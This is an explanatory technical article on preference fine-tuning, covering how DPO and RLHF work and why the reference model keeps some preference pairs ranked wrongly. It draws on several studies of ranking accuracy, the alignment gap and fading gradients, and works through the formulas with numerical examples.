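# Why some preference pairs resist fine-tuning and what holds the model in place

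## What does it mean for a preference pair to resist training?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which an optimizer adjusts the model to favour some responses over others. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). People or other models choose which response is preferred. Developers track progress with a loss, a number that falls as the model fits the pairs better. A pair resists training if, while the loss falls, the model still gives the rejected response more probability than the preferred one, or the preferred response itself becomes less likely.

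"Resist" describes training dynamics here and implies no intention in the model. An optimizer repeatedly uses the loss to compute which way to move the model's parameters, then takes a small step in that direction. A pair resists training when these steps add up to too little change or change the wrong probabilities.

### How a model assigns a probability to a response

Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on post-training, describes the basic mechanism. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens so far, and it produces a response by repeating this one token at a time. The probability of a whole response $y$ with $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

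$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability of the answer is their product, 0.02. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum: −0.69 − 0.92 − 2.30 = −3.91. Every further token adds a negative number, so long responses have very low probabilities even when each token is likely. If each token has probability 0.5, a 200-token response has a log-probability of about −139, and a 300-token response about −208.

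The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the actions are responses, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, with parameters $\theta$.

### Supervised fine-tuning, reward models and RLHF

A model that has only been pretrained continues text in the style of the internet documents it was trained on, so it often doesn't answer the questions it is given. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step method OpenAI used to address this when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

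The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and training raised the probability of those answers. SFT uses only good examples, so the model gets no information about which of two plausible answers is worse.

Comparisons supply that information and are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In the second step of the InstructGPT project, labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Ouyang and colleagues used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. The labels were noisy, with two labelers agreeing on a comparison about 73 percent of the time.

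In the third step, the policy wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to raise the scores. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

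### The Bradley-Terry model

To train a reward model on comparisons, one needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean an even split among raters. A difference of 1 means that 73 percent prefer the first response, and a difference of 3 means 95 percent. The reward model's loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, the negative log-probability of the choice that the rater made.

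The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. This property makes the derivation of DPO possible.

### Reward minus a penalty for moving away

A policy that maximized the learned reward without restraint would drift towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, and might collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT. The objective is

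$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses that the policy itself generates. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ always multiplies the KL term in what follows, so a larger $\beta$ means a stronger pull towards the reference model. Some papers define it inversely, with the coefficient on the reward, and their large values correspond to small ones here.

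This problem has an exact solution. Write the KL term as an average, divide everything by $-\beta$, and the task becomes to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log g(x,y)\big], \qquad g(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The function $g$ does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y g(x,y)$, turns it into a proper distribution $\pi^*$:

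$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

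Suppose the reference model gives $y_w$ a probability of 0.02, $y_l$ a probability of 0.20, and other responses the remaining 0.78. Suppose also that $y_w$ has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives $y_w$ about 0.053 and $y_l$ about 0.193. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier on $y_w$ before normalization is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and $y_w$ gets more than 99 percent of the probability.

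### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, and nobody can compute it in practice. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which the trainable policy's probability for a response differs from the reference model's. Putting $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ then yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

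$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The substitution costs nothing in generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that some policy represents every reward function, up to the harmless shift per prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response a probability above zero.

Two definitions make the loss easier to read. The margin of a model on a pair is the log-probability it gives $y_w$ minus the log-probability it gives $y_l$. The relative margin, $\Delta$, is the policy's margin minus the reference model's margin:

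$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss on a pair is simply $-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$. Its gradient, which tells the optimizer how the loss changes with the parameters, follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta \Delta)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

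The optimizer steps against the gradient, so the bracket supplies a direction that raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. The factor $\sigma(-\beta \Delta)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the relative margin grows, so pairs whose margin has already grown a lot contribute less to the update. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

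At the start of training, the weight is exactly 1/2 for every pair. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so $\Delta = 0$ and $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, whatever the value of $\beta$. A pair that the reference model ranks correctly by a thousand to one gets the same weight as a pair that it ranks wrongly by a thousand to one, although the brackets of the two pairs can differ in length and direction. The loss also starts at the same value for every pair, $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. In a training log from the DPO guide by the AI company Thinking Machines, the loss had only fallen to 0.684 about 8 percent of the way through the run.

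The coefficient $\beta$ enters the gradient twice, so descriptions of it can seem to conflict. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes $\beta$ as controlling the strength of the preference signal, while Lambert's *Lecture 6* describes it as the strength of the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference model. Both descriptions refer to the same formula, in which a larger $\beta$ scales up the first updates but also makes the weight decay sooner. The weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 when $\Delta$ reaches $1/\beta$, which is a relative margin of 10 for $\beta = 0.1$ and only 1 for $\beta = 1$.

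However, the weight never reaches zero. The loss on a single pair approaches zero only as $\Delta$ grows without limit, so the formula has no threshold past which a pair counts as learned. Whether a pair has been learned depends on where training stops and on how "learned" is defined.

### Three senses of "learned"

In the weakest sense, the policy has learned a pair when the relative margin is positive, meaning that the policy favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ more than the reference model did. The share of such pairs is the reward accuracy. In a stricter sense, the policy has learned a pair when the margin under the policy itself is positive, so that $y_w$ is more probable than $y_l$. The share of pairs that meet this condition is the ranking accuracy. In the last sense, the policy has learned a pair when it generates the preferred response more often than the reference model did.

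The pair from the earlier example shows how much these can differ. The reference model gives $y_w$ a probability of 0.02 and $y_l$ a probability of 0.20. The table lists four policies that training might produce, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| State of the policy | Probability of y_w | Probability of y_l | Margin | Relative margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.020 | 0.200 | −2.30 | 0 | 0.693 |
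| Both fall, y_l faster | 0.015 | 0.060 | −1.39 | +0.92 | 0.648 |
| y_w rises but stays behind | 0.060 | 0.120 | −0.69 | +1.61 | 0.616 |
| Both fall, y_l drops below y_w | 0.015 | 0.005 | +1.10 | +3.40 | 0.537 |
| y_w rises and leads | 0.060 | 0.020 | +1.10 | +3.40 | 0.537 |

When the probabilities of both responses fall and that of $y_l$ falls faster, the loss goes down and the relative margin is positive, so the pair counts as a success for reward accuracy. Yet the rejected response is still four times as likely as the preferred one, and the policy now produces the preferred one less often than before training. The probability taken from both responses has gone to other text, which the pair doesn't cover.

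The last two rows have identical losses because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Yet in one row the preferred response has become three times as likely as it was, and in the other its probability has fallen by a quarter. Lambert points to an example in practice, a DPO run on the billion-parameter model Olmo 1B, in which the gap between the two responses widened while the log-probability of the preferred one could still drift down.

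Someone watching a training run usually sees reward accuracy, the weakest of the three measures, which Hugging Face's trainer logs as "rewards/accuracies". The trainer also logs average log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, which would reveal a general decline, but its standard metrics do not include ranking accuracy.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, argue that ranking accuracy matters more in practice, because users receive text sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model. They acknowledge that response length can distort this measure. Preferred responses tend to be longer, and length alone lowers a response's probability, so a pair can count as wrongly ranked partly because $y_w$ has more tokens. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens corrects for length,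 but it is unclear how one would sample text from the normalized scores. A model could also learn to rank every pair correctly and still write badly, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

Researchers generally measure output quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's text to an alternative. The practical goal is for the model to write more answers of the preferred kind, not to reproduce a particular 300-token answer word for word. In the summarization experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO. A model could achieve such a win rate without learning many of its training pairs, because win rate measures what the model writes, not how it ranks any given pair.

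The reference model determines how much the choice between the first two senses matters for a given pair. The policy's margin equals the reference margin plus the relative margin. If the reference model already favours $y_w$, a positive relative margin, which reward accuracy counts as correct, means the policy also ranks the pair correctly. On a pessimistic pair, where the reference model gives $y_l$ the higher probability, the relative margin must exceed the reference model's deficit before the policy ranks the pair correctly. In the example the deficit is 2.30, so a policy with a relative margin of 0.92 still misranks the pair, although the training dashboard counts it as correct.

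## How often does preference training fail to reverse the model's ranking?

Chen and colleagues first raised this question in May 2024, when they measured ranking accuracy for more than a dozen open models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. The models are now old. The four preference-tuned ones, Llama 2 7B Chat, Tulu 2 DPO 7B, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT, all date from 2023 or early 2024 and have about seven billion parameters.

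### Accuracy near the level of chance

All four models scored below 60 percent on most of the datasets. On the test split of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which records crowdworkers' choices between two chatbot replies, the models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 46 or 47 percent of pairs, slightly below chance. On Stanford Human Preferences, whose labels come from Reddit upvotes, the figure was 23 or 24 percent.

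Response length explains part of this. Normalizing the probabilities by length raised accuracy to 51–53 percent on HH-RLHF and 42–45 percent on Stanford Human Preferences. This removes most of the below-chance results, but accuracy is still close to chance.

The 60 percent figure doesn't hold for every dataset. On a dataset of synthetic instructions, three of the four models reached 94 or 95 percent after length normalization. Scores were about 3 percent on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt and labels from GPT-4. But Chen and colleagues counted an UltraFeedback example as correct only if the model put all four responses in the right order, which random guessing would achieve about 4 percent of the time.

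The measurements for Zephyr and Tulu include the versions before DPO. After DPO, Zephyr's length-normalized accuracy on HH-RLHF went from 49.5 to 50.9 percent, and Tulu's went from 51.8 to 51.4 percent. Both changes are within the sampling error for 1,000 examples. However, developers had not documented the training data for many of these models, so a misranked pair could be one that the model failed to learn or one that it never saw.

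### The alignment gap

Because of the pull towards the reference model, even perfect training might leave some pairs in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues calculated an idealized ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs that the policy would rank correctly if training found the exact optimum for the true human preferences. They calculated it from the reference model's probabilities, the value of $\beta$ and the share of raters who preferred each response.

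Most datasets don't record that last number. They contain one person's choice or a majority vote, known as a hard label, so a pair on which 55 percent of people agree gets the same label as one on which everyone agrees. Chen and colleagues therefore used the validation set of AlpacaFarm, which includes several raters' individual votes. They did not know every model's $\beta$, so they tried five values between 0.01 and 10. The table shows the observed accuracy next to the median of the five idealized accuracies.

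| Model | Observed, length-normalized | Idealized, length-normalized | Observed, raw | Idealized, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

Chen and colleagues call the difference the alignment gap, and it ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. The choice of $\beta$ does not explain the gap, because the lowest idealized value for any model, 67 percent, is higher than every observed value.

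The idealized values are rough estimates, because each comes from only a few votes. If 70 percent of people prefer a response, four raters will all choose it about 24 percent of the time ($0.7^4$). When the vote is unanimous, Chen and colleagues set the share to 99.9 percent, which can make a pair look easier to correct than it is. The error matters most when $\beta$ is large, because when $\beta$ is very small, almost any majority is enough to reverse the reference model's ranking.

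### Following pairs through training

To see whether models learn the pairs they are actually trained on, Chen and colleagues ran DPO themselves. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds for each model. Before DPO, each model went through supervised fine-tuning. During DPO, they tracked 1,000 randomly chosen training pairs and sorted them into four groups:

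- pairs that the reference model ranked correctly and the policy still did
- pairs that went from correct to incorrect
- pairs that went from incorrect to correct
- pairs that were incorrect before and remained so

The loss fell steadily in every group except the one whose pairs went from correct to incorrect, but the rankings hardly changed. In the Pythia run that Chen and colleagues describe in most detail, fewer than 10 percent of the initially wrong pairs had become correct by the point of lowest validation loss. Training usually stops there because the model afterwards fits its training pairs better but does worse on pairs it has not seen.

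By a rough estimate, these reversals change overall accuracy only slightly. Chen and colleagues found that Pythia 2.8B, before any fine-tuning, ranked about 47 percent of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly. If the reference model starts from a similar level, it ranks about 530 of the 1,000 pairs incorrectly. Reversing a tenth of those raises ranking accuracy by about five percentage points, or less if training also reverses some correct rankings.

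Ranking accuracy did improve substantially later in training, but only far past the point of overfitting. Pythia and GPT-2 trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, and most of these runs reached their lowest validation loss after the first epoch. Further training could therefore reverse at least some of the stuck pairs, but at the expense of performance on new data. Llama 2 7B trained for only one epoch, so its runs provide much less evidence about later training.

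All of these runs used one dataset, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. They expect the result to hold on other data because their theoretical analysis doesn't depend on the dataset. They also counted flips using raw probabilities, without correcting for length, and this affects which pairs appear to be stuck.

### What the stuck pairs look like

Chen and colleagues show a few of the training pairs on which the reference model most strongly favoured the rejected response. In the most extreme case, a user who has been asking about VPN services says they will check a review site. The preferred response gives about 150 words of further advice, while the rejected one is "You're welcome."

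The reference model's log-probability is 457.6 higher for the two-word reply than for the longer one. Length alone could produce a gap of this size, even if the advice in the longer reply is not unusual for the model. A 150-word response has roughly 190 tokens, and if each has a probability of about 0.09, their log-probabilities add up to around −457.

This pair's loss at the best checkpoint, averaged over three seeds, was 3.05, far above the initial 0.693. A loss above the starting value means that the relative margin is negative, so the policy favours the rejected response even more than the reference model did. The other two examples of hard pairs had losses of 2.2 and 0.95, so on average training had pushed all three in the wrong direction.

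Chen and colleagues report that the hard pairs were substantially longer than the easy ones and had more ambiguous labels. They base this on reading examples rather than a systematic count, but the examples fit the description. In one, a user asks for real-world cases of brainwashing, and the preferred response offers Orwell's novel *1984*. In another, the preferred response is a list of bath toys that includes comic books and breaks off mid-item.

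A pair may fail to flip even when its deficit in the reference model is small. Chen and colleagues list one pair as easy to flip because its deficit was only 0.26, yet its loss ended at 0.86, higher than at the start. The preference label for this pair is at least debatable, since the user wants ideas for heavy things to put inside a piano and the preferred response suggests calling it a "dumpster fire piano".

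Doubtful labels are common in preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites human agreement of only 59 to 68 percent for UltraFeedback, and an independent reward model's rankings matched about 75 percent of the dataset's. Removing the pairs where the two differed improved DPO's results on almost all benchmarks for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A ranking accuracy of 100 percent is therefore the wrong target for a dataset like this, and some of the pairs that resist training may be ones a developer would rather remove.

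### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Three later studies measured ranking accuracy on somewhat newer models, but none covers a model released in 2025 or 2026. They also don't repeat the experiment that tracked individual pairs until validation loss was lowest.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback prompts and tested the resulting models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses independently of their quality. The DPO models averaged between 53 and 56 percent, much like the models of 2024, but accuracy varied widely across pairs. It was about 90 percent when the better response also had the better style, 55 to 59 percent when the styles were equal, and 13 to 19 percent when the better response had the worse style. The scores seem to follow style much more than content. Even their own method, designed to raise ranking accuracy,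 reached only 16 to 25 percent on these last pairs.

DPO models did better on pairs from the training distribution, ranking between 65 and 82 percent of them correctly, depending on the model. These figures come from a second training dataset and are much more encouraging than the HH-RLHF result. The two results are only loosely comparable, though, because Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by the policy's own probabilities but don't say whether they scored the DPO models this way or relative to the reference model. Scoring relative to the reference model would make the figures reward accuracies.

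In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, Li (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Length-normalized accuracy ranged from 61 to 77 percent and increased with model size. It was high on code and lower on refusals and safety.

In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) dealt with ambiguous labels by keeping only prompts for which a reward model's scores clearly separated each response from the next. They then trained base models with PL-DPO, a version of DPO for ranked lists of responses, and tested them on new prompts. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones. All figures are length-normalized.

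| Study | Model | Test pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | AlpacaFarm | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Tulu 2 7B | AlpacaFarm | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| Li | Qwen2.5 0.5B | RewardBench | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| Li | Qwen2.5 7B | RewardBench | 72.6% | 77.1% |
| Haldar and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Clearly ranked responses | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| Haldar and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Clearly ranked responses | 67.9% | 68.5% |

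"Before" and "after" mean before and after DPO or PL-DPO, except in Li's rows, which compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. That tuning involves more than preference training, so Li's gains don't measure the effect of preference training alone.

The claim that models rank fewer than 60 percent of pairs correctly no longer holds in general, since larger Qwen2.5 models comfortably exceed that figure on pairs with clear labels. The finding that tuning adds little accuracy has held up better. The models had most of their accuracy before tuning, which added between 0.5 and 4.5 points. The runs by Haldar and colleagues were short, with one pass over 1,675 prompts, and updated only a small set of added parameters, so longer training might have achieved more.

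### The dispute over the measure

Researchers disagree about whether ranking accuracy matters for the quality of a model's answers. Deng and colleagues regard it as the main factor in the success of DPO and similar methods. Their results are consistent with this view, since their method ranked pairs better than DPO and had a higher win rate in all four of their training setups. *Preference learning made easy* (2025), subtitled "Everything should be understood through win rate", takes the opposite position.

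Haldar and colleagues provide some evidence for the second view. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with two variants of their own method. One variant ranked 56.6 percent of pairs correctly and beat the base model in 70 percent of comparisons, while the other ranked 55.4 percent correctly and won 81 percent. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training and then diverged.

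Li's reason to expect such divergence is that a response's probability reflects how typical its wording, format and length are, and a typical response may not be useful or correct. Win rate is also imperfect because it depends on the judge. The judge model in *Preference learning made easy* matched only 68.8 percent of the preference labels in the evaluation data.

Chen and colleagues take a position between the two. They study ranking accuracy because many preference algorithms aim to increase it and because it helps show how those algorithms work.

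## How does the reference model keep a pair in the wrong order?

The reference model can keep a preference pair in the wrong order in two ways. For some pairs, even training to the optimum would leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. For others, updates can fade or training can end before the policy has reversed the order. The loss falls in both cases, even though the order stays wrong.

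### When perfect training keeps the wrong order

The optimal RLHF policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Subtract the log-probabilities of the two responses to get its margin on a pair, and the rescaling constant cancels. With $m$ for a model's margin, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the two rewards, this leaves

$$m^* = m_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r_w - r_l}{\beta}$$

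The optimal margin is therefore the reference margin plus a correction. In the Bradley-Terry model, the share $\alpha$ of raters who prefer $y_w$ equals $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, so the reward difference is $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ and

$$m^* = m_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate their idealized ranking accuracy, and they show that it also follows from the DPO loss. If a share $\alpha$ of raters choose $y_w$ and the rest choose $y_l$, the average loss on the pair is $-\alpha \log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = \alpha$, and solving for the relative margin $\Delta$ gives the same correction.

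Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference margin is −20 nats. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and 20 nats correspond to a probability ratio of about 485 million to one.) If 80 percent of raters prefer $y_w$, the correction is $\log 4 / 0.1$, or 13.9 nats. The optimal margin is −6.1, and the rejected response remains about 460 times as likely as the preferred one. If 90 percent prefer $y_w$, the correction is 22.0 nats, so the optimal margin is +2.0 and the preferred response is about seven times as likely as the rejected one.

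If $c = -m_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's deficit on a pessimistic pair, the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly only if the share of raters who prefer $y_w$ exceeds $\sigma(\beta c)$. This threshold depends strongly on $\beta$. For a deficit of 20 nats, it is about 55 percent when $\beta$ is 0.01 and 88 percent when $\beta$ is 0.1. When $\beta$ is 1, no more than about two raters in a billion may disagree.

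Deficits of this size are common because log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback and found a standard deviation of 46.69 nats. They calculated that 45.5 percent of the pairs would stay in the wrong order at the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$.

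That figure is probably too high. The average correction in their data is 0.20 nats, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means an average reward difference of 0.02. In the Bradley-Terry model, that difference corresponds to raters splitting 50.5 to 49.5. Human agreement on UltraFeedback is low but still higher than this, so the reward scores were probably on a smaller scale than the formula assumes. With corrections this small, the 45.5 percent is almost the same as the share of pessimistic pairs.

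By a rough estimate, many pairs would stay in the wrong order even with larger corrections. If the reference margins follow a bell curve with the spread that Yang and colleagues measured, about 34 percent of pairs would stay wrong with 80 percent agreement on every pair, and about 28 percent with 90 percent agreement. With 99.9 percent agreement, the value that Chen and colleagues assumed for unanimous votes, the estimate drops to 6 percent. This helps explain why their idealized accuracies were so high.

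### The loss at which a ranking flips

The policy starts training with the reference model's margin and must gain $c$ nats to correct a pessimistic pair. Its relative margin is $\Delta = m - m_{\text{ref}} = m + c$, so the DPO loss on the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m + c)\big)$$

This falls steadily as the policy's margin $m$ rises. At $m = 0$, where the two responses are equally likely, it equals $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. It follows that the policy has closed the deficit only if

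$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Chen and colleagues prove that this is the threshold. The gradient weight at the same point is $\sigma(-\beta c)$. The table gives both values for $\beta = 0.1$. Its first row is the example pair from the first section, to which the reference model gave probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20.

| Deficit c (nats) | Rater share needed at the optimum | Loss at the flip | Gradient weight at the flip | Slowdown from fading |
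|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 56% | 0.585 | 0.443 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.269 | 1.4 times |
| 20 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.119 | 2.1 times |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 | 15 times |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 1,100 times |

The last column comes from a simplified calculation. Suppose that a pair is the only one in training and that the bracket in the DPO gradient, which sets the direction of the update, keeps a constant length. The relative margin then grows at a rate proportional to the weight, $1/(1+e^{\beta\Delta})$. Closing the deficit takes a time proportional to

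$$\int_0^c \big(1 + e^{\beta\Delta}\big)\, d\Delta = c + \frac{e^{\beta c} - 1}{\beta}$$

If the weight stayed at its initial value of 1/2, the training time would be $2c$. The column shows the actual training time divided by $2c$. The fading gradient roughly doubles the training time for a deficit of 20 nats and multiplies it by 15 for a deficit of 50 nats. For a deficit of 100 nats, no realistic run would be long enough.

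If the reference model strongly favors the wrong response, the pair is hard to correct even before its weight fades. When a pair's loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.5 at $\beta = 0.1$, its relative margin has grown by only 4.3 nats, which is enough to correct the first pair in the table and none of the others.

The loss on a pair is therefore a poor guide to its ranking without the reference margin. A pair that the reference model ranks correctly by 20 nats stays correct until its loss exceeds 2.13, three times the starting value, while a pair that it ranks incorrectly by 20 nats is still wrong at a loss of 0.2. When Chen and colleagues plotted loss against reference margin for 1,000 training pairs, the pairs that the policy ranked correctly were mostly those the reference model had already ranked correctly.

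The threshold depends only on $\beta$ and the reference model's probabilities, so a developer can calculate it for every pair before training and list the pairs that are unlikely to flip.

### Premature satisfaction

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this early fading "premature satisfaction". On a pessimistic pair, the gradient weight drops below its starting value as soon as the policy's margin exceeds the reference margin, even if the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. In the paper's example, $\beta$ is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy's margin has risen to −1. The relative margin is 2, so the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.119, even though the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one.

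Yuan and colleagues searched over $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.1 in their own DPO runs, and the effect is much weaker at those values. With the same two margins, the weight would be 0.45 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.495 at $\beta = 0.01$. At these settings, premature satisfaction becomes serious only when the deficit is tens or hundreds of nats.

It can occur only on pessimistic pairs, so Yuan and colleagues measured how common those are. They calculated the reference margin of every pair in UltraFeedback's training split for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one trained further with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model. The share of pessimistic pairs fell with further training but was still about 45 percent for the SimPO version, so choosing a better reference model removes only part of the problem.

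Some of these pairs may reflect length more than quality. SimPO trains on length-normalized probabilities, while Yuan and colleagues calculated the margins without normalizing.

Yuan and colleagues also ran DPO from the supervised version of the model for one epoch, with $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The resulting policy ranked only 55.9 percent of held-out pairs correctly. A single pass at a low learning rate may not have moved the margins far enough, and the policy also had to generalize to pairs outside the training set. Fading gradients are unlikely to be the main reason, because at $\beta = 0.01$ the weight is still 0.45 when a deficit of 20 nats closes and 0.38 when a deficit of 50 nats closes.

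The reference margin did make some difference in this experiment. Yuan and colleagues trained a variant that treats the reference margin as zero on pessimistic pairs, with all other settings the same, and it ranked 60.4 percent of pairs correctly. The variant gives pessimistic pairs more weight from the first step, so its gain doesn't depend on gradients having faded.

Premature satisfaction also does not explain the hardest pair that Chen and colleagues describe, in which the reference model strongly favoured "You're welcome." over a longer reply about VPN services. The gradient weight on any pair is $1 - e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss, so this pair's average loss of 3.05 corresponds to a weight of about 0.95, close to the maximum. The pair's own gradient was therefore strong and in the right direction, but its relative margin still became negative. Something else in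 training, such as updates from other pairs, must have outweighed that gradient.

### Why a single label has no finite optimum

The break-even shares in the table assume that the training data record how many raters prefer each response. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the loss treats $\alpha$ as 1 and the correction $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ is infinite. A higher margin then always gives a lower loss, whatever the size of the deficit or the value of $\beta$.

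When each pair has a single label, a policy that could fit every pair separately and train forever would eventually correct all the pairs that the reference model ranks in the wrong order. In practice, the gradient shrinks and developers stop training when validation loss is lowest, so many of these pairs stay in the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues point out that an infinite margin is the correct optimum only if everyone prefers $y_w$, which a single vote cannot establish. If 80 percent of people prefer $y_w$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, the relative margin should stop growing at 13.9 nats, but training on a single label keeps increasing it.

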